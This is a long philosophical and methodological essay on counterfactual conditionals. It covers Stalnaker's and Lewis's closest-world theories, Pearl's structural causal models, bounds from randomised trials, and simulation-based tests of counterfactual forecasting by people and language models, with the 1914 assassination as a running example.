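In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) started from how people decide whether to believe a conditional. They add the "if" part to their beliefs, give up whatever conflicts with it, and then consider whether the "then" part is true. Stalnaker turned this into a truth condition by replacing the adjusted beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things could have been. "If A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B is true in the world where A happens and everything else differs as little as possible from ours. He called the rule that picks this world a selection function. If A did happen, the rule must pick our own world.

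To test the model's sentence, we look for the world most like ours in which the driver doesn't take the turn, and check whether a war starts there in 1914. A counterfactual can be true even if the turn and the war are unconnected. If the great powers would have fought that year whatever happened in Sarajevo, then "had the driver gone straight on, there would have been a war" is true.

Two natural ways of arguing are unreliable on this theory. One is to add details to the condition. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" can be true even though "if I had soaked this match overnight and then struck it, it would have lit" is false. The other is to chain conditionals together. Stalnaker's example is J. Edgar Hoover, the anti-communist head of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. But we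 can't conclude that he would have been a traitor if he had been born a Russian, because the second conditional is about an American Hoover.

Historians often chain counterfactuals together, but a chain of true counterfactuals can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose the archduke would have lived if the driver had gone straight on, and that the closest world in which he lives is one where Princip's pistol jams and the police arrest him. Then "had the archduke lived, Austria-Hungary would have quarrelled with Serbia over Princip's arrest" may be true. It doesn't follow that going straight on would have led to that quarrel, since Princip would never have drawn his pistol. A chain is valid only if each link includes the earlier conditions, so the second link has to be about a world where the archduke lives because the driver went straight on.

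Stalnaker left it to context, including the speaker's purpose, to determine which world is closest, because he didn't think logic could. The philosopher W.V. Quine gave a well-known example, "If Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War". It seems right to add "he would have used the atom bomb" in a conversation about Caesar's ruthlessness, and "he would have used catapults" in one about his weapons. Facts about the actual world still matter, though, so a counterfactual isn't merely a report about someone's imagination. When Stalnaker wonders what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday, he is thinking of a world with the same boss in the same mood, so he can learn something about that world by asking the boss's secretary.

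### What counts as close

David Lewis changed the theory to allow several worlds to be equally close, and required B to be true in all of the closest worlds where A is true. His official definition also covers cases where worlds get closer and closer without any being the closest. In 1973 he proposed that closeness was just overall similarity, in the ordinary sense.

Kit Fine raised a problem with Lewis's proposal in 1975. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles at Russia, and never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses the button and a short circuit stops the missiles is far more like ours than a world with a nuclear war, so that claim is false on Lewis's proposal.

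The archduke example has the same problem. Suppose the driver goes straight on, but another assassin kills the archduke an hour later and the war starts on schedule. That world is much more like ours than one without the First World War. If overall similarity were the test, "there would have been no war" would be false for almost any small change to the events of 1914, however much the war depended on what was changed.

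In 1979 Lewis replaced overall similarity with an ordered list of priorities:

1. Avoid large and widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Make the region of time and space that matches our world exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts.

The closest worlds now match ours exactly until moments before the turn. Then a tiny violation of the laws occurs, perhaps a few nerve cells firing differently in the driver's brain, and he goes straight on. After that, events follow the laws. A second small violation that provided another assassin would count against a world, and the resulting war would make that world only approximately similar to ours, which counts for almost nothing. The list handles Nixon's button in the same way. For 1914, the list specifies which situation historians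 should consider, though it doesn't settle whether there would have been a war.

The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser noticed a counterexample to the list. Someone invites you to bet on heads, you decline, and the coin lands heads. It seems true that if you had bet, you would have won. But the coin landed after you would have bet, so whether it lands heads in the closest worlds depends on whether approximate similarity counts a little or not at all. Lewis admitted that he didn't know what to say about such cases. Other critics doubt that a list like this could be more than a summary of our verdicts. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, Hájek objects to both "similar" and "the most", and elsewhere he complains that science has no use for such a notion of similarity.

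### A coin that nobody tossed

Suppose that a fair coin was never tossed, and that the result of a toss would have been pure chance. Stalnaker's selection function picks one world in which someone tosses it, and in that world it lands either heads or tails. So either "it would have landed heads" or "it would have landed tails" must be true. This is an instance of a principle called conditional excluded middle. On Lewis's theory, worlds with heads and worlds with tails are equally close, so both sentences are false.

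Ordinary speech tends to support Stalnaker's view. He noticed that people deny "If Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess" by insisting that if Kennedy were alive, we would be. This makes sense if one of the two sentences has to be true. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz report in *Illusions of Commutativity* that evidence of this kind has recently made that principle more popular. Most people would also say that the untossed coin had a 50% chance of landing heads, which is odd if "it would have landed heads" is false.

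On the other hand, it is hard to see what could make one of the sentences true. Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* quotes two stories that Stalnaker told about this in 1984. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, but a thief runs off with it before they can look. Tweedledee is sure that it landed heads and Tweedledum that it landed tails, and one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker said that neither is right in this case unless some further fact settles the question.

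He made this fit his theory by using supervaluation, which Thomason used for predictions. Nothing determines whether to choose a world with heads or a world with tails, so neither sentence is true or false. But "either it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" is true whichever world one chooses. The alternative is to insist that exactly one of the two sentences is true even though nothing physical settles which. *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* argues that the principle refutes physicalism, roughly the view that the physical facts fix all the others. The paper treats the principle as valid, so it rejects physicalism.

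For 1914, the theories differ if some of the closest worlds have a war and others don't. On Lewis's theory, "there would have been no war" and "there would have been a war" are then both false. On Stalnaker's later view, both are indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false. A model that gave opposite answers to two users would have made two false statements on Lewis's theory and two indeterminate ones on Stalnaker's.

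Under both theories, if someone actually tossed a coin and it landed heads, then "if someone had tossed it, it would have landed heads" is true, because our own world is the closest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* says that this inference sounds questionable, but that Lewis and Stalnaker both accepted it and thought the sentence was true but odd to say.

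### The structural account

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed an account that doesn't rely on similarity. It uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that say how each variable depends on its causes, including some that nobody observes. Take a deliberately crude model of 1914, in which every variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- N: somebody told the driver that the route had changed. (On the usual account, nobody did, which is why he turned.)
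- T: he took the turn, with T = 1 − N.
- S: Princip shot the archduke, with S = T.
- R: Austria-Hungary's leaders were ready to go to war over such a killing.
- Q: some other quarrel was going to start a war in 1914 anyway.
- W: there was a war in 1914. W is 1 if S and R are both 1, or if Q is 1, and otherwise 0.

R and Q are the unobserved factors that matter here. Suppose they are independent, with a 50% chance that the leaders were ready and a 20% chance of another quarrel. (I have made up these numbers.) A hundred such years would on average look like this:

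| Leaders ready (R) | Other quarrel (Q) | Years | War if Princip shoots | War if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | 40 | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | 40 | No | No |

Pearl's method has three steps:

1. Infer the unobserved factors from what actually happened. Princip shot the archduke and there was a war, which rules out the last row and leaves 60 of the 100 years. The driver turned, so N is 0.
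2. Change the variable in the "if" part. We delete the equation for T and set T to 0, leaving N, R and Q as they were.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it. S becomes 0, so there is a war only if there was another quarrel, which is the case in 20 of the 60 years.

The probability that there would have been no war is therefore two-thirds. Before the drive, someone using the same equations would have made a causal forecast of an 80% chance of no war if the driver went straight on. The counterfactual probability is lower because the war that happened is some evidence that another quarrel was already under way.

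The two-thirds measures our uncertainty about which row we are in. Within each row, the model's sentence is either true or false, because the equations have only one solution once the unobserved factors are fixed. Conditional excluded middle is therefore built into models like this. To include the untossed coin, we would have to add a hidden factor that fixes how it would have landed, but we supposed that no such factor exists.

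### Changing an event without changing its causes

In the second step, the driver goes straight on even though nobody told him about the new route. The equation no longer applies to him, much as a small violation of the laws stopped him turning on Lewis's account. If there was no other quarrel and the laws would then have preserved the peace, both accounts make the model's sentence true. This is how they compare on the examples so far:

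| Counterfactual | Lewis's list of 1979 | Structural model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the turn, there would have been no war (if there was no other quarrel) | True | True |
| Without the turn, somebody would have told the driver about the new route | False | False |
| If you had bet on heads, you would have won | Unclear | True |
| If someone had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads | False | True or false, depending on an added hidden factor |

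The structural account works better for the bet example. Your bet does not affect the coin, so the coin keeps its actual result when we recompute.

The second row is a counterfactual that reasons back from an event to its causes, which philosophers call backtracking. Both accounts make it false, but a biographer might reasonably say it. If the driver always followed his instructions, he would have gone straight on only if somebody had given him the right ones. In an example from Frank Jackson, a thrill-seeking friend who is not suicidal sits on the edge of a high roof. If she had jumped, she would have fallen to her death. But it also seems reasonable to say that if she had jumped, she would first have made sure there was a net.

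A defender of closest worlds can allow for this by changing what counts as close. If the context requires the driver to behave in character, the closest world is one where someone tells him about the route, and everything before that is also slightly different. In a structural model, we can get the same result by treating "he didn't turn" as evidence, so that T = 0 implies N = 1, but then we aren't using Pearl's second step. The choice of reading can also affect what we conclude about the war, because officials careful enough to brief the driver might also have cancelled the drive after a bomb narrowly missed the archduke that morning.

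The structural account works best for simple conditions, and researchers still disagree about how it should handle one such as "if he had gone straight on or stopped". It is also unclear whether the account explains counterfactuals or presupposes them, since the equation for W already specifies whether there would have been a war if Princip had not fired. Two historians who disagree about 1914 would give Q different values, so they would get different answers from the three steps, though they would at least know that they disagreed about Q.

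### Whether most counterfactuals are false

Hájek draws a much more radical conclusion from the untossed coin. He thinks that if the result is a matter of chance, there is no particular way the coin would have landed, so both Tweedledee and Tweedledum are wrong. In his view, "it would have landed heads" is false even if the coin is weighted so that the chance of tails is one in a million.

To see why, suppose that whatever is likely enough would happen. Imagine tossing the weighted coin 100 million times. By this rule, the first toss would land heads, the second would too, and so on. Together, these results imply that every toss would land heads. But the chance of that is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so by the same rule, at least one toss would land tails. To avoid this contradiction, Hájek has to reject either the rule or the step of combining the results. He rejects the rule, because if one thing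 would have happened and another would have happened, it is hard to deny that both would have.

The problem also arises for 1914, with much less extreme probabilities. Suppose that after an uneventful drive, each of the 26 weeks left in the year had a 98% chance of passing without a war, given peace until then. If a 95% chance is enough to make a counterfactual true, each week would have been peaceful, so there would have been no war in 1914. But the chance of peace in all 26 weeks is only 59%.

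Hájek then argues that chance is nearly everywhere. According to quantum mechanics, a billiard ball has a tiny chance of passing through the ball it hits, and someone who jumps has a tiny chance of not coming down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "If I were in my office, I would breathe normally." There would be a tiny chance that all the air escaped, so it might escape, and this seems to contradict the claim that I would breathe normally. The same argument applies to most "would" claims. Hájek thinks these claims are false but usually fine to assert, and that we mistake being fine to assert for being true.

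One reply is that "would" covers only the possibilities that matter in the conversation. Karen Lewis argues that when someone talks about her office, the possibility of the air escaping is irrelevant, so "I would breathe normally" is true. Critics answer that physics still gives the air some chance of escaping, so Lewis has to deny either that there would be such a chance or that it means the air might escape. The reply does little to support the model's claim about 1914, because a conversation about the causes of the war should include the possibility of a second crisis in the Balkans.

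Another reply replaces "would" with "would probably". "If someone had tossed the weighted coin, it would probably have landed heads" seems true even if Hájek is right, because it describes the chance and not the result. Some philosophers define the relevant chance as the chance shortly before it became settled that the condition was false. This definition works well for coins, but "shortly before" is vague, and the chance of peace could have been different an hour before the turn. The reply also concedes Hájek's point about the sentence without "probably". Hannes Leitgeb counts that sentence as true when the chance is high enough, but he must then give up the step that combines separate results.

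Alexander Kocurek replies that Hájek has shown less than he claims. On Kocurek's view, "the archduke would have reached the hospital" and "he might not have reached it" can't both be settled as true. But a claim that isn't settled as true needn't be false, and most ordinary counterfactuals are unsettled. This resembles Thomason's view of claims made in May about the June vote, except that the vote eventually takes place, while no later event settles how an untossed coin would have landed.

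Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, defends the ordinary claims more directly. He suggests that some of them are made true by basic, unobservable facts about what would have happened, which he calls "counterfacts". On this view, "It might have landed tails" casts doubt on whether we know that the coin would have landed heads, not on whether that claim is true. This is like Ockham's single actual future, extended to events that never take place, and it is open to the objection Belnap and Green made to that view, that it is difficult to say what such a fact would consist in.

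I find the indeterminate view the most plausible of these for coins, because it explains why neither of the Tweedles seems right without making nearly everything we say about missed chances false. But it is not much more favourable to the 1914 sentence than Hájek's view is, since the unqualified claim is true only if every way things could have gone was peaceful.

### Flat, hedged and explicit answers

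The user asked how much the wrong turn mattered. Here are three answers a model could give:

- Flat: "Had the driver not taken the wrong turn, there would have been no war in 1914."
- Hedged: "Had the driver not taken the wrong turn, there would probably have been no war in 1914."
- Explicit: "Suppose the driver had gone straight on, and everything up to that moment had been the same. Austria-Hungary would probably have had no murder to avenge that July. But other quarrels could still have started a war between great powers before the end of the year, and I would put the chance of that at about one in three."

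The flat answer is true only if peace was in some sense guaranteed, or if there are counterfacts that happen to favour it. It is also a good candidate for a negligent falsehood by the standard of Evans and colleagues, since it suggests much more confidence than anyone could justify. A flat answer is fine for "if I had struck this match, it would have lit", because the chance of failure is small and everybody understands that the match was dry.

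The hedged answer avoids claiming certainty, but it doesn't specify how high the probability is, which we have seen is a problem with "probably" in general. Readers also can't tell whether it refers to a situation where the driver happens to go straight on or one where the visit is better organised, and the probability of war could be different in each. "There might have been no war" would be even vaguer, like "the bank may cut".

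The explicit answer specifies when the imagined history diverges from the real one, which also rules out the backtracking reading. It replaces "war", which could include any small conflict, with "a war between great powers", and it specifies which possibilities remain open. Otherwise, a selection function, Lewis's list or a set of equations would have to supply these details without the user seeing them.

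But a model can misuse this form, because adding details to a condition can change whether the counterfactual is true. "Had the driver gone straight on and no other crisis arisen, there would have been no war" is a different claim from the original, and is nearly certain only because the added condition removes almost every other way for the war to start. A model should therefore keep fixed what had already happened and what the turn couldn't have affected, and give a probability for the rest. It should say when it departs from this, as it might for someone studying the archduke's security who wants to know what would have happened if the visit had been better organised.

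## Checking counterfactual claims about the world

The explicit answer about 1914 put the chance of some other war that year at about one in three. Nobody can score that estimate against an outcome, because the driver took the turn and we can't observe what would have happened if he hadn't. The claim that a cut in March would have lowered unemployment has the same problem. Checking such claims requires a substitute for the history that didn't happen. People have tried other patients, replayed computer games, archives and sets of equations, but it isn't always obvious which claim the substitute tests.

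### What an experiment leaves open

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatment at random. Apart from the treatment, the two groups differ only by chance, so the untreated patients show how the treated ones would, on average, have done without it. If 70% of a large treated group recover and 40% of the untreated group do, the treatment raises the recovery rate by about 30 percentage points. Evidence about a counterfactual doesn't get much better than this, but it tells us about the group rather than any one patient.

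A patient who took the treatment and recovered may want to know whether she would have recovered anyway. Two structural causal models of an even simpler treatment show why a trial can't tell her. In both, the outcome depends only on the treatment and on a hidden fair coin toss for each patient:

| Hidden toss | First model, untreated | First model, treated | Second model, untreated | Second model, treated |
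|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers | Doesn't recover |
| Tails | Doesn't recover | Doesn't recover | Doesn't recover | Recovers |

In the first model, the treatment does nothing. In the second, it reverses every patient's outcome, curing half of them and harming the other half. In both models, 50% of patients recover with the treatment and 50% without it, so no trial, however large, can distinguish between them.

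Applying Pearl's three steps to a treated patient who recovered gives a different result in each model. In the first model, her toss must have been heads, so she would have recovered untreated. In the second, it must have been tails, so she wouldn't have.

A patient with frequent headaches can take aspirin for one and nothing for the next. The second headache shows how the first would have gone without aspirin only if the hidden factor is the same both times, and the trial can't establish that either.

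### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates with examples. "What does a symptom tell us about the disease?" is about association, and observation can answer it. "If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" is about the effect of an action, and experiments can answer it. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a counterfactual question about a single case.

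Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that the facts in a lower layer generally don't determine the facts in a higher one. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) says the theorem holds for almost all structural causal models. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains it using pairs of models, like the two above. For a typical model, there is another that gives the same answer to every question about experiments but a different answer to some counterfactual question.

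There are exceptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that observation never establishes all the effects of actions without added assumptions, but that experiments do establish the counterfactuals if the model is fully deterministic. Recovery rates of 0% or 100% help in a similar way. If nobody ever recovers from a disease without treatment, every treated patient who recovers would have stayed ill without it. This is roughly why the claim "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems so safe.

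*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) restates the layers in terms of the outcomes a person would have with and without the treatment. A trial shows how common each outcome is in each group, but not how a person's outcome with the treatment relates to their outcome without it, because nobody is in both groups.

### Bounds, and assumptions that narrow them

The theorem doesn't mean that anything goes. In the trial with recovery rates of 70% and 40%, there are four kinds of patient, and their shares have to add up to those rates. Here are three of the possibilities:

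| Kind of patient | Fewest helped | Outcomes independent | Most helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 40% | 28% | 10% |
| Recovers only if treated | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| Recovers only if untreated | 0% | 12% | 30% |
| Doesn't recover either way | 30% | 18% | 0% |

In every column, the first two rows add up to 70%, and the first and third add up to 40%. If p is the recovery rate with treatment and q the rate without it, the share who recover only because of the treatment lies between

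max(0, p − q) and min(p, 1 − q)

which here means between 30% and 60%. A larger trial would measure the two rates more precisely but wouldn't narrow this range.

For a patient who took the treatment and recovered, we divide the lower and upper bounds by the 70% of treated patients who recovered. The probability that she would not have recovered without the treatment is therefore between 43% and 86%. Because this range includes values on both sides of 50%, a court couldn't decide from the trial whether the treatment "more likely than not" made the difference.

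One way to get a single number is to assume that the treatment never harms anybody. Then everyone who would recover untreated would also recover if treated, so the first column is correct and the probability for our patient is 43%. This assumption may be reasonable for a vitamin, but surgery kills some people who would have lived without it. Another option is to assume that a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are independent, which gives the middle column and a probability of 60%. This assumption is hard to believe, because a generally healthy person probably does better with or without treatment.

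More information about patients can narrow the range without either assumption. Suppose a blood test before treatment divides them into two equal groups. In group A, 90% recover with the treatment and 70% without it. In group B, 50% recover with it and 10% without it. The averages are still 70% and 40%, but the formula gives 20% to 30% for group A and 40% to 50% for group B. The overall share is therefore between 30% and 40%. If our patient was in group A, the probability that she needed the treatment is between 22% and 33%. If she was in group B, it is at least 80%.

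The statistician Philip Dawid thinks we should mostly stop asking counterfactual questions. In *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000), he argued that someone choosing a treatment needs to know only the two recovery rates and how much she values recovery. The best choice is the same under all three columns of the table, so it makes no practical difference which column is right. He objected to assumptions that change the conclusion but that no data could test, and he called it fatalism to suppose that each patient has a fixed outcome under the treatment she doesn't get.

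Dawid's advice is persuasive for decisions, but a doctor who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it might care about the difference between the first and last columns. In the last column, 30% of patients fail to recover because of the treatment, while in the first nobody does. The advice also doesn't help with questions about blame, which are about an outcome that has already happened rather than a choice of policy. For example, a worker who lost her job in May might ask a chatbot whether the bank's March decision was responsible.

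Her question is also harder to test by experiment than the patient's. Central banks don't set interest rates at random, so economists have to estimate the average effect of rate cuts from countries and years that differ in many ways. Even if they knew that average exactly, they still wouldn't know the effect of one particular cut, just as the trial's average doesn't show how the treatment affects one particular patient.

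### History with a restart button

A computer can rerun a simulated history with one thing changed. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, based a programme called FOCUS on this. Intelligence analysts draw lessons from claims such as "we would have avoided the failure if we had double-checked our assumptions". According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there had been little research into how often such claims, or the lessons drawn from them, are right.

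Quartz's *how individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round, in which four teams read about one run of a simulation and then estimated how it would have gone if something had been different. In one run of the strategy game Civilization V, which the computer played against itself, the Inca had become by far the strongest empire by turn 500. The teams had to say what would have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up on turn 0.

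The team of superforecasters had a 57-page report on that game and data from 50 others. Ezra Karger, then a PhD student in economics, began with the 50 games. Each had six civilizations, so he had 300 cases from which to work out how often each outcome occurred. Elaine Rich, a retired pharmacist, condensed the report to about 200 words. They considered the river only after that, reading players' forums and arguing with teammates. One argument was that a weaker start could help the Inca, because their rivals would attack somebody else.

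Over a year, 30 superforecasters answered 100 such questions about four simulations, including a pandemic. They finished 0.6 standard deviations above the control group, students training to be intelligence analysts. The contractor Raytheon BBN's team, volunteers from the general public who followed a structured procedure, finished 0.37 above the students. The fourth team did about as well as the students. Epidemiologists who had advised the superforecasters on the pandemic also made forecasts, which Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who worked with the superforecasters' team, called "way off".

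These results suggest that some people are better than others at this kind of question, but they don't separate the effect of a team's method from that of choosing its members. Quartz noted that no research from the programme had yet been published. IARPA now claims that FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary doesn't include scores, and no journal article with the programme's overall results appears to be public.

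### Language models in altered games

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) later applied the same idea to language models in *ForecastBench-Sim*, which uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. The model gets a report of around 300 lines on the state of a game at turn 60. It then forecasts events between turns 90 and 270, for example whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. Each game is new and the model can't search the web, so it can't remember or look up the outcome.

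The questions were hard even when nothing about the game was changed. Among the nine models that Lee and colleagues studied most closely, Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose score was worse than it would have been had it always answered 50%. The models answered almost perfectly when the answer was in the report, so they weren't misreading it. Ten people who tried a small set of questions did no better, as a group, than if they had assigned equal probability to every possible answer.

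To test causal forecasts, the researchers copied the saved game at the forecast turn and edited the copy. In one pilot they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in the other they added 500 gold to its treasury. They then let the edited copy play on and scored the forecasts against what happened.

The main measure is intervention gain. Each model forecasts the same event twice, once without information about the change and once with it. The gain is how much closer the second forecast is to the outcome in the altered game. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a civilization will be rich at turn 90, raises this to 60% when told about the republic, and the civilization does become rich in the altered game. On the Brier score, its error falls from 0.36 to 0.16, a gain of 0.20.

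The average gain was positive for all nine models in both pilots, between 0.029 and 0.057 for the republic and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold. This shows that the models tended to move their forecasts in the right direction. It is a weak test, though, because the baseline forecast was made without a relevant fact. If the question is whether a treasury will pass some threshold, a model can gain just by adding 500 to its estimate of the treasury.

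The gain might also come from the mere presence of an "if" in the question, which could prompt more reasoning or hedging. To test this, Lee and colleagues ran a placebo control on a tenth model, Claude Opus 4.5, replacing the real change with an "if" clause that changed nothing. The model's Brier score fell only slightly, from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real switch to a republic, it rose to 0.360.

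Lee and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the content of the change and not just to the wording, and for Opus 4.5 that seems right. It took the republic into account, but its forecasts were bad. Its score of 0.360 is much worse than 0.169, and worse than answering 50% throughout. The researchers don't reconcile this with the positive gains of the other nine models. Possibly the altered games were harder to forecast, or Opus 4.5 had a wrong idea of what a republic does in Freeciv. They call these pilots demonstrations, not a fully powered benchmark, and add that skill in a simplified game with rule-based opponents may not carry over to worlds where opponents are adaptive and human-like.

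The questions also call for causal forecasts from turn 60 rather than strict counterfactuals, because the model isn't shown how the original game went. FOCUS came closer to testing strict counterfactuals, since its forecasters had read about what actually happened before they considered the change.

### The same luck or new luck

Programs usually generate a game's random events, such as the result of a battle, from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence of random numbers. Researchers can therefore rerun an altered game with the same seed or with a different one, and the two methods test different claims.

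If they use a new seed each time, they learn how often the Inca would dominate without their river. FOCUS researchers similarly ran the pandemic simulation many times with schools open and many times with schools closed, and compared the averages. If they use the original seed, they keep the original game's random numbers and change only the river, so they learn what would have happened in that particular game. Pearl's method likewise keeps the unobserved factors fixed when it changes the variable in the "if" part.

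If we write the two models of the hidden coin toss as computer programs, both give a 50% recovery rate over thousands of runs with new seeds, with or without treatment. We can tell the programs apart by rerunning a single patient with the same seed and switching only her treatment. Her outcome stays the same in the first program and flips in the second.

In a large game, reusing the random seed doesn't guarantee that unrelated chance events turn out the same way. Suppose that the Inca build one ship fewer without their river, and that each ship uses up one random number. Every later event then gets a number that would have gone to a different event, so a battle on another continent may go the other way just because it got a different number. A programmer can prevent this by giving each event its own sequence of random numbers. But she could set up those sequences in different ways that leave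 the probability of every outcome unchanged and still give different answers about what would have happened in one particular game. The answer therefore depends on her code, and if the real world involves chance, we have no such code to inspect.

Lee and colleagues don't say whether their altered games kept the original seed. They suggest that a future version could replay each starting position many times with new seeds and compare forecasts with the event's frequency. With 400 replays, that frequency would usually be within five percentage points of the true probability in the game. An evaluator could then check a single 60% forecast almost directly, which is impossible for real events. This would test causal forecasts very well, but it would not test claims about what would have happened in one particular game.

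### Judging what-ifs about real history

Historians can't rerun events to check a counterfactual claim, so people rely on opinion. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to think it would, while liberals did not. Tetlock (2015) recalls in *Edge Master Class 2015* that the answers tracked political ideology so closely that the question could have served as an item on an ideology scale. Both sides agreed that Reagan had nearly died when a gunman shot him in 1981, but they disagreed about what would have happened without him. Tetlock compares this to running experiments in which "you always get to invent the data in the control group".

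Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, tried to impose some discipline with six criteria. The first is clarity, which *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020) quotes as a demand to specify both the imagined change and its supposed result. The full set is roughly:

- Clarity: state exactly what is different and what would have followed.
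- Logical consistency: the assumptions that connect the two must fit with each other and with the change.
- Historical consistency: alter as few known facts as possible.
- Theoretical consistency: respect well-established theories.
- Statistical consistency: respect well-established statistical patterns.
- Projectability: the same reasoning should yield predictions that somebody can test elsewhere.

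"Had the bank cut in March, unemployment would be lower now" fails the first criterion because it doesn't give the size of the cut or the effect. A version in which unemployment fell by two points within a week would fail on theory and statistics, since firms don't hire that fast. The last criterion is the most useful for checking a language model. If the model's claim about March is based on a belief that cuts lower unemployment within three months, the same belief implies forecasts about the next few cuts, which an evaluator can score. These forecasts would test the general belief, but March might still have been an exception.

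The criteria are better at excluding claims than at choosing between the ones that remain. Tetlock describes two habits of mind, which the case of 1914 shows clearly. Some people imagine history moving further and further from its actual course, so that without the assassination there is no world war, no Bolshevik regime and no Nazis. Others imagine it returning to that course, reasoning that the European system was unstable and something else would have started the war. A careful writer can make either story satisfy all six criteria. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, calls many of the criteria that social scientists have proposed "unrealistic and overly restrictive" and proposes eight of his own for counterfactuals with plausible conditions.

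Lebow is more optimistic about evidence. He points out that historians already infer motives and causes from indirect evidence, so counterfactual history differs from ordinary history only in degree. His best example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Former officials and many scholars believed that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would not have sent missiles to Cuba if President Kennedy had been firmer beforehand. Their view assumed that Khrushchev had doubted Kennedy's resolve. Evidence from the Gorbachev era suggested instead that Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop them.

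The archives undermined one link in the argument, and the counterfactual lost most of its support without anyone having to observe a firmer Kennedy. An evaluator can test a chatbot's answer the same way, by asking it to spell out the links in its argument and checking each one that concerns something that actually happened. For the March claim, she could look up whether firms were putting off investment that spring because of borrowing costs. The claim is doubtful if they weren't and more plausible if they were, though the size of the effect would still be a guess.

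Evaluators can also check counterfactual judgements for coherence. Tetlock and Lebow asked experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when all more violent endings became impossible. These are the same point, so the answers should match. But the experts saw noticeably more room for other outcomes when they answered the second question. In related exercises, people who had thought through several violent endings gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. The same check would work on a language model, though coherent answers can still be false.

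Tetlock also considers judging the forecaster instead of the claim. Suppose that before the invasion of Iraq, one group had forecast what would happen if the United States invaded, and another had forecast what would happen if it didn't. After the invasion, we would know who had foreseen the sectarian conflict. The political scientist Robert Axelrod answered that it is reasonable to trust those forecasters about what would have happened without an invasion only if both forecasts draw on the same knowledge. Someone who understands Iraqi politics may be a good guide to both, but predicting what Washington will do takes a different skill.

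A little evidence from simulations suggests that accuracy about what happened isn't a strong guide to accuracy about what would have happened. In the poster *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021) had teams of three answer what-if questions about simulated games, and tried various ways of combining the members' answers. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about factual outcomes should have helped if factual accuracy were a strong guide, but it made the result slightly worse than giving everyone equal weight (by 0.0019 on their scale, where the best method improved it by 0.0066). These differences are tiny, and the poster doesn't report whether they could be due to chance.

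### Right answers inside a given model

Tests of language models' causal reasoning are much easier to build when each question specifies everything that matters. A program can then calculate the correct answer, and an evaluator can mark thousands of answers without waiting for anything to happen. CLadder, a 2023 benchmark by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, is a test of this kind. Lee and colleagues describe such tests as scoring formal inference over toy graphs, which are small diagrams of which things affect which.

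Suppose a question states that a high interest rate reduces borrowing, and that unemployment rises if and only if borrowing falls. The bank kept its rate high, borrowing fell and unemployment rose. Would unemployment have risen if the bank had lowered its rate enough to keep borrowing up? The answer is no. If the premises are changed so that unemployment also rises whenever foreign demand falls, and foreign demand did fall, the answer is yes. A language model that gets both right has reasoned correctly from the stated premises, but its answers are not evidence about whether foreign demand affects unemployment in the actual economy.

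A good score shows that a model can work out what follows from the assumptions it is given. This skill is worth testing because a model without it will get real counterfactuals wrong even when it knows the facts. But the score measures only validity, which is whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions. For the conclusion to be true of the world, the assumptions must also be true, or wrong only in ways that don't affect the conclusion.

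Such tests can also hide the problem of the two models with the coin toss. Suppose a question gives recovery rates of 70% with treatment and 40% without, and asks how likely it is that a treated patient who recovered needed the treatment. The correct answer is "between 43% and 86%". If the marking scheme expects 60%, its writers have assumed that a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are independent, and declining to give a single number is a better response than 60%. To make one number correct, the question has to include the equations or an extra assumption, which a real patient's doctor doesn't have.

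Outside the test, somebody also has to work out what causes what, which is hard even under ideal conditions. *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) describes a programme in which research teams studied four simulated societies. The organisers knew every causal link in these societies because other teams had programmed them. The researchers could collect data and run experiments that would be impossible in a real society. Even so, no team found more than 27% of the true links in any test, and at most 43% of the links a team proposed were real. Naugle and colleagues found no evidence that collecting more data helped, though the programme was too small to rule it out.

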